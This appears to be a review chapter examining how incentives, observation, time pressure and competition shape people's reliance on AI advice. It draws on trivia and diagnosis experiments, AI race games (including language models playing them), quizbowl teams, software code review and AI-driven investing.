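Financial incentives made people with AI 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of just under 2 points in each experiment. Where advice was optional, these participants also asked for it on fewer questions when they had incentives (4.9 instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other). The effect on declining was less consistent. It was close to zero when participants read the rule only once and about 6 points when the researchers made the money harder to forget.

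Even so, among people with money at stake, those with AI did far worse than those without it. Based on the averages from the experiment that repeated the rule, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it. People with AI also did not notice how poor the advice was. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

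Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person could know beforehand, and nobody told the participants how bad this model was at film details. Several stronger models the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so a participant used to such models had some reason to expect a good answer. The results are better evidence that people fail to recognise which questions an AI system cannot answer, and that a small payment helps them only a little.

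*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* includes an experiment that paid participants for each correct answer and gave them immediate feedback. These incentives may have weakened people's reliance on the AI's wrong answers, but did not remove it. The researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up, so the payment may have led some to verify the advice and others to trust their own guess. The experiments also cannot show how people would behave with an AI that was usually right, where declining or overruling its advice would often be a mistake.

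### Higher stakes and longer thought

Raising the stakes of a whole task may work differently from paying for each answer. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) analysed how 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from X-ray-like pictures of creatures made of blocks. Each person judged 40 pictures alone and then again with an AI that was right about 28 of them. Johnson told a low-stakes group that the disease was mild and that they would start to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. Johnson told the high-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received the £4.50 in the end.

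People in the high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses with AI but were no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they ended up with the wrong diagnosis more often than the low-stakes group, a statistically significant difference of small to medium size (r = 0.27). This count includes cases where the person would have been wrong without advice. Among cases where the person's first diagnosis was right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 33% of the time in the high-stakes group and 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

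In Johnson's low-stakes group, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer when they spent longer on the case. In the high-stakes group, the extra time made practically no difference. Johnson concludes that people under higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but based on the published coefficients, thinking longer seems only to have stopped helping, not to have done harm. Participants also chose how long to spend, and people spend longer on hard cases, so the results cannot establish what more time would do.

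The two groups differed in the size of the bonus, the seriousness of the disease and the accuracy they had to reach, and any of these could have produced the result. Participants may have thought a 90% target was unreachable with an AI that was wrong on three pictures in ten. Both groups gave the importance of the diagnoses the highest possible median rating, so it is doubtful that one group felt the stakes were much higher than the other did.

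### Pay for working without the AI

An employer might instead reward people for reaching the answer themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why this might be needed. Suppose that a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_A and the person with probability P_H, the person does best to accept the advice when

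P_A ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of answering alone is worth 0.6 pence. A person who would be right 70% of the time alone should then accept advice that is right only 60% of the time. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance. The choice makes sense for the person, given the effort, but an employer who needs accurate answers gets fewer of them. In the model, a bonus of λ/P_H for each correct answer found independently removes the overreliance, where λ is the value of the effort and P_H is the person's chance of being right alone. The bonus in this example is just under 0.9 pence.

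An experiment tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. The AI was better than people on ten of the pictures, worse on ten and about equal on ten. Participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then chose either to accept the answer or to solve the picture themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for solving pictures on which the AI had low confidence.

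People accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the picture 50.5% of the time with no bonus, 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. The fixed bonus in effect halved the reward for accepting advice, while a correct answer that people worked out themselves earned 6 pence in either scheme. That cut was evidently enough to deter most people from accepting the advice.

Acceptance also fell where the AI was better than people, from 73.4% to 29.7% with the fixed bonus and 52.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues count this as underreliance. Yet accuracy on those pictures rose from 81.4% to 84.1% and 87.1%, respectively, so people cannot have been discarding correct answers on a large scale. Several people admitted choosing "solve" and then entering the AI's answer to collect the bonus. "Solve" answers that matched the AI's appeared at a rate of 45% under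 the fixed bonus, compared with 17% with no bonus. Some of those matches must be honest, because anyone who recognises a picture correctly will agree with a correct AI. An employer who pays for independent work and sees only the final answer cannot tell whether it was copied.

Overall accuracy changed only slightly, from 64.3% with no bonus to 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, but their test statistics are about ten times what groups of 60 would normally give for effects this small. On an ordinary calculation, neither difference would be distinguishable from chance. Nor would the larger gain, from 49.9% to 57.3%, that the targeted bonus brought where people were better than the AI. The fall in acceptance is large enough that it would still be distinguishable from chance.

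People may also put in less effort because the AI is good. In an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications and varied the quality of the AI recommendations some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, and their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI. The loss of attention outweighed the better advice, whereas people who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit should check less as advice improves but still do better overall.

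### Being watched

Being observed can make people less willing to take good advice, even when only their pride is at stake. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people in the United States classify 50 blurred pictures. For each picture, they gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. Almog truthfully told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. One randomly chosen picture decided whether they earned a $5 bonus, and all had to join a short video call afterwards to learn the result. Half also knew that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

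The group that did not expect a review switched to the AI's answer on 44% of the pictures, and those who expected one did so 4.5 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 8.6 points). Final accuracy was 80.9% in the group without a review and 2.7 points lower in the group expecting one (interval roughly 0.5 to 4.9). The two groups' first answers were equally accurate and took about as long, so the loss came from rejecting advice. Almog estimates that when those expecting a review kept their own answer over the AI's, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Even the group without a review relied on the AI too little, because accepting every recommendation would have given 85% accuracy.

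In the group that expected a review, 42 people said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the other group. In an exploratory analysis, the drop in AI use was concentrated among participants from ethnic minorities. The experiment was not designed to test this, and the groups were small.

The researcher on the call reviewed only how much people had used the AI, not whether they had been right or had checked anything. A manager who looks at mistakes would create a different pressure. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who were accountable for their accuracy followed faulty automated aids less often. Almog mentions contrary evidence that a recommendation may protect judges from blame when a decision turns out badly, much as shared mistakes protect a manager's reputation. Workplaces can also remove the stigma of using AI. Almog cites a study of child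 protection staff whose managers encouraged them to consult an AI tool and trained them to recognize where they had knowledge the tool lacked. The combination improved decisions.

### Why the results conflict

Time pressure makes people keep the answer they have first, so its effect on reliance varies. People rely too much on the AI when its answer comes first and is wrong, and too little when they have already settled on a worse answer of their own. The evidence for this pattern is limited. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study of automated aids in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced it.

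Being observed using AI led people to rely on it too little. Paying people for working alone made them openly accept less advice, both good and bad, but changed their answers much less. The results for stakes conflict more seriously. Money reduced reliance on wrong advice about films, while higher stakes may have increased it in Johnson's diagnosis task. A likely explanation is that motivation helps only when people can find out whether the advice is right. People asked about a film may remember the scene, and they can look it up or decline to answer. Johnson's participants had to choose a diagnosis with only a skill they had learned a few minutes earlier to guide them. In the economic models, higher stakes raise the loss from an error, but this gives people no reason to check when checking would catch almost no errors. An experiment that varied both the stakes and the access to an independent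 source could test this explanation.

The presence of advice usually affected accuracy more than the pressure did. Without payment for accuracy, wrong AI answers cut the share of correct answers about films from 27.5% to 9.2%, and wrong answers lowered accuracy on reasoning puzzles by 15 points. Time limits, payments for accuracy and observation mostly changed accuracy by a few points. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, and the pressures were mild. Participants stood to lose a few pence or dollars, most answers took seconds or minutes, and none affected a real patient.

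A time limit is also a poor substitute for competition. No participant in any of these experiments could win anything by acting before somebody else. The pathologists' countdown stopped everyone at the same point, whereas a firm competing with a rival decides how long to check and gains if it stops first. Holstein and colleagues came closest to giving people that decision, because anyone who spent time solving one picture had less time for the others, but they gave every group the same five minutes.

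## Experiments on people competing with rivals

Two recent experiments put people in real competition with each other. One had participants race without AI advice, and the other provided AI advice but lacked a comparison group of people who had no rival.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Safe development can stand for any careful but slower way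 of working, such as checking advice before using it.

Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. But it raised the risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, which was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

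Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 60% and each player has chosen Unsafe once in five rounds, so both are at 5.5 steps. In the sixth round, one chooses Unsafe, earns 2.4 units and moves to 7 steps. The other chooses Safe, earns 0.6 units and moves to 6.5. The first player has now chosen Unsafe in two of six rounds, so their risk of a setback is 20%. If the race ends here, the first player wins the prize, but a setback would wipe out both the prize and all their other earnings from the race. The second player keeps the small sums they earned in the rounds. If the race continues, both players see these figures before they choose again.

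A tiny lead is enough to win, which gives players the same temptation as in the preemption models described earlier. In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins and can expect about 103 units. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only 27 units, or 7 if the maximum risk is 90%.

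Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% maximum risk and 56.4% at 90%. The groups were large enough to make a drop of more than about 6 percentage points unlikely.

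Fernández Domingos and Han then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was barely significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). However, the level of risk may not explain the whole difference, because the groups took part at different times and came from different mixes of countries. South Africans made up 69% of the 10%-risk group but only 23% of the 60%-risk group.

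### Matching a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. For a player whose own last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%.

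The effect of race position depended on the player's last move. If both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that ignored these combinations, players in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, therefore holds for only some decisions.

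Even there, fear of losing may not be why players chose Unsafe. The setback could hit only players who won or tied, so someone who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without any risk and earn 1.4 units more per round. A firm that acts on bad AI advice usually suffers the loss whether or not it is ahead.

Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because researchers who search data for patterns can examine many combinations of variables, and some will look significant by chance. The result can also depend on the choice of model. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression allows some pairs to be more inclined to choose Unsafe than others. In that model, a rival's Unsafe move would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to only about 57%, and the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

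The patterns also do not establish cause, because a rival's last move was a response to what the player had done earlier. Researchers could test this directly by pairing people with a computer that chose Unsafe at random moments. Players who then chose Unsafe too would be reacting to the computer's move, since their own earlier moves could not have caused it.

The experiment also cannot measure the effect of competition, because every participant had one rival, the same prize and the same advantage from speed. Only the maximum risk changed. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival, because it paid more in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit. They also review older contest experiments without AI, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Those results support the idea that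 competition can make people less careful, though they vary with the contest's rules and participants.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) ran the same two-player race with seven language models and compared their choices with those of the original participants. The team included Fernández Domingos and Han, so this was not an independent replication. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models from Google. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human average.

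Players with similar averages still played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' sequences of moves and positions into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 player that fitted a pattern fell into one of the same two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players. Claude Opus 5 and its rival both chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so their moves matched and Claude Opus 5 only appeared to be copying.

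Instructions had a much larger effect on the models than risk preferences had on people. In the models tested this way, describing the company executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people. Simulations that use language models in place of managers, such as the insurance simulation described earlier, therefore need testing against real people before anyone treats their results as forecasts.

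Some of the models also raced in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model showed the steady decline in care that race theory often predicts as rivals are added. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this was not a clean test of the theory.

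### Quizbowl teams with AI teammates

Quizbowl is a trivia contest in which teams race to answer some questions and can discuss others before answering. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before playing, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems whose accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. The top three teams in each tournament won gift cards worth $50 to $150.

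At the start of each round, teams raced to buzz in and answer a question while the moderator was still reading it. A correct answer earned 10 points, but a wrong answer before the moderator finished reading lost 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. The AI teammates could buzz in without approval, but a team could mute one for the rest of the game.

The team that answered correctly then got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the players first agreed on an answer, which recorded what they would have said without advice. They then saw an answer from each AI, with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving their final answer.

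AI advice raised the teams' accuracy on the bonus questions from 42.8% for their first answers to 81.7% for their final answers. An AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

Gor and colleagues report overreliance of 1.7% and underreliance of 3.9%, but these are shares of different sets of decisions. Overreliance here means that the team switched from a right first answer to a wrong AI answer, which happened in about 11 of the 666 cases where the team started with the right answer. Underreliance means that the team kept a wrong first answer although at least one AI had offered the right one, which happened in about 39 of 998 such cases. The two sets should not overlap, but together they exceed the stated total of 1,440 decisions, so the exact rates are a little uncertain.

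Both rates rose sharply when the AI teammates misled the team:

| Team's first answer | What the AI teammates answered | Team's mistake | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | At least one agreed with the team | Gave up its right answer | 0.5% of 604 |
| Right | Neither agreed with the team | Gave up its right answer | 12.9% of 62 |
| Wrong | One agreed with the team, the other was right | Kept its wrong answer | 64.5% of 31 |
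| Wrong | At least one was right, neither agreed with the team | Kept its wrong answer | 2.0% of 967 |

Gor and colleagues count a team's decision to keep a wrong answer that one AI supported as underreliance on the other AI, but it could equally count as overreliance on the first. A second adviser can worsen a team's answers if it gives people a reason to stop looking for a better one.

The 1.7% also leaves out most cases in which teams followed wrong advice. In about half of all decisions, the team had no answer or was unsure of it. Teams took an AI's answer in 96.3% of these cases, and the AI was right in 73.4% of them. If these rates apply to all 1,440 decisions, the teams adopted roughly 190 wrong AI answers. Few of these count as overreliance under the paper's definition because the team usually had no right answer to give up, but all of them count under the broader definition of following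 wrong advice. Taking the AI's answer was still sensible, since a guess with a good chance of earning 10 points is better than no answer.

In the part of the game where teams raced to buzz in, they tended to trust their AI teammates for too long. About 73% of decisions to mute an AI came later than the best moment, and 18% came too early. Identifying that moment requires knowing in advance which questions the AI will get wrong, so some delay was unavoidable. Eight of the nine teams still scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active throughout.

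The tournaments are evidence that rivalry doesn't simply make people trust AI blindly. Players who wanted to win seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and they silenced AI teammates that lost them points. When their AI teammates disagreed, players picked the right answer 27% of the time early on and 75% later.

But the tournaments do not show that rivalry makes people more careful either, because they had no comparison group without a rival. The players were experts who could quickly see how well their AI teammates performed. The bonus questions also rewarded accuracy over speed, because only one team was answering, so the other team could not get ahead if it took a few more seconds to think. The results therefore do not contradict the economic models, which predict that rivals will skip checks when acting first gives them an advantage.

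### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure the effect of competition by randomly assigning people to work with or without a rival, giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and letting them spend time checking it. A limited search of recent preprints found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere.

Some studies have part of the design needed to test whether competition changes how people use AI advice. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who used AI during a 24-hour computer-security contest, but all of them were competing. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 people run firms in markets of three. Each firm decided how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The researchers varied the advice the firms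 received but kept the number of rivals the same.

One group in that experiment received advice to produce less than was best for a firm acting alone. Nobody told them the advice was biased. They produced less and earned higher profits, because lower output kept prices high. If all three firms had followed the advice fully, the price would have averaged about 38, compared with 25.75 under ordinary competition and 50.50 if they had acted together as a monopoly. Adopting biased advice can therefore benefit all the competitors while their customers pay higher prices.

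In the missing experiment, everyone would receive the same advice and know roughly how often it was wrong. They could also open a reliable source that gave the correct answer but took, say, a minute to consult. Some people would work alone for a fixed prize. Others would compete against someone with the same advice for a larger prize, which would go to whoever gave the right answer first. Researchers would record how often people opened the source and how often they followed the advice. They would also have to set the prizes so that checking was worth the time for someone working alone, since otherwise few people would check even without a rival.

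A third group could work alone for a prize that shrank over time, so that delay cost them about as much on average as it cost people facing a rival. If this group checked as rarely as the competitors, the cost of delay would explain the result. If the competitors checked even less, rivalry itself would also be reducing checking, for example through a dislike of losing or a fear that the other person was about to answer. Another version could take money from a charity for each wrong answer, to test whether competitors also become more willing to put others at risk.

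An experiment would need about 390 people in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who check the advice, or somewhat more if paired rivals influenced each other. With three groups, it would need roughly two and a half times as many people as the 471 Fernández Domingos and Han recruited online for their race.

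## Field data from software teams, investors and scientists

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely decide who works against a rival and who works alone. They have to compare people before and after competitive pressure changed, or compare people who do similar work but gain different amounts by finishing first. Records from software companies, financial markets and one field of biology are detailed enough to try these comparisons.

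### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

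The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change over the same months. They estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18% over all the months of use, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

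The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and review changed:

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
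| Someone merged it | 91% | 85% |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but they could not keep up with the increase in volume. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Given the shares above, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to roughly 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 99.

A pull request without human review may still have been verified. The developer who asked an AI tool for the code may have read and tested it before proposing it, but the company's records do not show how carefully. AI tools also reviewed most of the changes, although this carries the risk of shared blind spots described earlier. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI reviewers.

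Human review also became slower for the changes that still went through it. After adjusting for size, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a reviewer's comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company cleared its backlog by letting more changes bypass human review.

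Each additional pull request lengthened the queue for everybody else's, whereas in the earlier example of two firms, a check took the same time however many others were checking. A longer wait gives people a reason to skip review even if they trust the code no more than before. A tool that speeds up writing code but not reviewing it can therefore reduce checking even without a rival or deadline.

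The target gave people a reason to merge quickly, since an unreviewed change counted for as much as a reviewed one. But the study cannot isolate the target's effect on review, because the whole company received it at once and there is no comparison group that used AI without it. Output rose by only about 10% when the target was announced, and most of the growth followed each developer's own use of AI. This suggests that reviewers struggled mainly with the volume of code, although the target may have encouraged developers to produce more of it. The target also came from management, and the study does not measure pressure from rival companies.

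### What a flat revert rate can show

As review thinned out, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If reviewers had been stopping many changes that would soon have broken the product, reverts should have become more common, so the fall is evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures.

The revert rate is weak evidence about anything else. A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault and finds it easier to undo the change than to fix the fault. The rate therefore doesn't count undiscovered security holes or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays constant. If 20 of 1,000 pull requests are reverts and volume triples, the same 2% means 60 reverts. He et al. estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts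 as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

Developers often repair a fault instead of reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 2.1 times for new features. He and colleagues did not have the records to tell whether the additional fixes cleared old bugs or repaired new ones in AI-written code. They did find that in the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but the increase for new features was almost as large. The 0.3-point gap between the two increases could easily be chance, and its p-value of 0.78 implies that a true gap above about 2.5 points is unlikely. The test would miss a fault that took more than a week to appear or that a colleague repaired.

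They also estimated that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier work, possibly because developers make most reverts by hand. This estimate does not measure how often AI-labelled pull requests were themselves undone.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as stable, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The rise in unmerged pull requests could mean that people were still rejecting bad changes, or that AI made it easier to start work and abandon it.

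Other research on AI-written code has mixed results. He and colleagues cite a large study by Liu and co-authors, which found that such code introduces technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder). They also cite their own earlier study of open-source projects, where using Cursor, an AI coding tool, led to faster development but a lasting drop in quality. But they also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and co-authors that found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI.

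By the rule given earlier, a company may be right to review less when it can undo a bad change in minutes. That justification is weaker for changes that could expose customers' data, because reverting the change does not undo the exposure. An average revert rate does not show whether the company reserved its reviewers for such changes.

### From written code to released software

A pull request is one stage in producing software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that carry out a task on their own.

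Developers who adopted every type of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes ("commits") and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing code and preparing it for launch.

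They estimate how well AI output can make up for a shortage of human work at each stage, and arrive at an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means hardly at all. A simplified version with equal weights shows the consequence. Let A be the amount of code that reaches a stage and H the human work available there, both starting at 1. Output is then

Y = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people also do more work.

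These results are evidence against the idea that developers now ship whatever an AI tool produces, because releases should then have risen much more. However, the human work that limits releases may not be checking. Developers may need time to decide what to build, and a release can contain many more changes than it used to. The data come mostly from public projects, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The company that He and colleagues studied also shows that managers can remove a bottleneck by letting code bypass it.

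Faster development does not seem to have attracted more users overall. The number of new applications rose by differing amounts in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, and changed little on SourceForge, a download site. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new applications failed to find a modest audience. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. A single developer might still gain by launching before a rival, even if total use does not grow.

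### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

Share trading should offer early adopters a clear reward. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The October 2025 version of their paper covers 4,123 US stocks from October 2021 to May 2024. All the headlines postdate the model's training data, so that data could not have included the price movements that followed.

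When the market first reacted to news, a portfolio based on GPT-4's ratings of the headlines moved in the predicted direction on 93% of days for overnight headlines and 89% for headlines during trading hours. Investors could not have profited from this first reaction, because it is over before they can trade. But prices tended to drift further in the same direction for another day or two. Buying the stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

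Trading costs could easily erase that gain. An investor who replaces every holding each day needs four trades to open and close both the purchases and the bets against stocks, so the gain disappears once the average trade costs more than 8.5 basis points. The drift was also strongest after bad news and in small companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only participants with very low costs, such as market makers (firms that trade continuously with other investors), could exploit the pattern.

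An investor who followed these ratings would repeatedly adopt unverified AI advice. That can be sensible when each position is small, because unrelated mistakes largely cancel out across the portfolio. Spending two days checking a headline would also use up most of the time in which it is useful for trading. But the approach is dangerous if the model misreads many headlines in the same way on the same day.

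The strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the decline "suggestive evidence" that prices became more accurate as more investors used language models.

The spread of ChatGPT and GPT-4 can hardly explain the fall in the Sharpe ratio from 6.54 to 3.68. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so nobody could have used them to earn the returns for 2021 and nearly all of 2022. The later figures are also imprecise. A Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 1 when calculated from a year of daily returns and roughly 1.5 from five months, so the drop from 2.33 to 1.22 could be chance. The decline is what one would expect if early adopters competed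 the reward away, but other changes in the market could also have caused it.

Lopez-Lira himself said in an i3 Invest interview, *Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Assistant Professor at the University of Florida*, that the simple version of the strategy had probably stopped working already, though it might do better in less efficient markets. According to the interview, the strategy had worked even after 25 basis points of trading costs. If those costs covered a whole day's trading, the later average return of 34 basis points would leave only 9 after costs.

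The size of the reward also depended on the kind of news. Prices adjusted almost at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, so there was little to gain by acting on GPT-4's reading. Prices adjusted more slowly to trades by company insiders and presentations at specialist conferences. An early adopter therefore gains most from news that is hard to interpret, and the model's reading of that news is probably also the hardest for a person to check.

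### Hedge funds that use generative AI

Professional investors' actual returns are better evidence of a reward for early adoption than the returns of a simulated strategy. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch. Hedge funds that adopted it earned 2–4% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for expected returns, but other kinds of investment fund gained nothing.

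The estimate has changed between versions. An earlier abstract by Sheng gives 3–5% a year, and a draft that Sheng and colleagues circulated in May 2025 gives 1.8–3.5%. All versions point to a gain, but its size evidently depends on choices in the analysis.

The researchers had to infer which funds used AI from how they traded. Goyal (2025) describes the method in a discussion that shares the paper's title, *Generative AI and Asset Management*. For each fund and quarter, one regression predicts changes in the fund's holdings from a set of standard variables, and another adds a score that ChatGPT assigned to each stock. If adding the score explains more of the changes, the fund appears to rely on generative AI. A fund with good human analysts might look like a ChatGPT user if its analysts and ChatGPT drew the same conclusions from the same information. The sharp rise in measured reliance after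 ChatGPT's launch makes this less likely to be the full explanation, and Sheng and colleagues also checked the measure against a survey of fund managers.

Selection is harder to rule out, because better funds may have adopted AI sooner and might have pulled ahead anyway. Sheng and colleagues compared how adopters' and non-adopters' returns changed over time, which removes any constant advantage but not a growing one. The earlier abstract by Sheng includes a test based on ChatGPT outages. Funds do not choose when the service fails, so a loss of performance linked to outages would be better evidence that the AI itself contributed.

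The gains also did not go to every early adopter. In their May 2025 draft, Sheng and colleagues found no significant benefit for smaller, younger or less active hedge funds, and traced the gains to funds with AI specialists. Those specialists may have helped their funds act faster, or may have known when to distrust ChatGPT. We cannot tell which from the returns, because they do not show whether anyone checked the advice. They do suggest that a small firm would be unwise to copy a large one's speed in the hope of the same gains.

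Funds that used older forms of AI provide a longer record. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2025), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied AI-driven investing since the early 2010s. NBER's summary of the research, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, counts a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentions AI techniques. These hedge funds did better than others in the early years, but their lead shrank, even among the early adopters. An August 2025 version of the paper found that AI funds also beat other funds run by the same advisers, so skilled advisers do not fully explain the early lead.

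Being early thus seems to have brought a temporary gain. A firm that expects the gain to vanish soon has more reason to hurry rather than wait for a check, since a later start would earn little. Once the gain has gone, the firm loses little by waiting.

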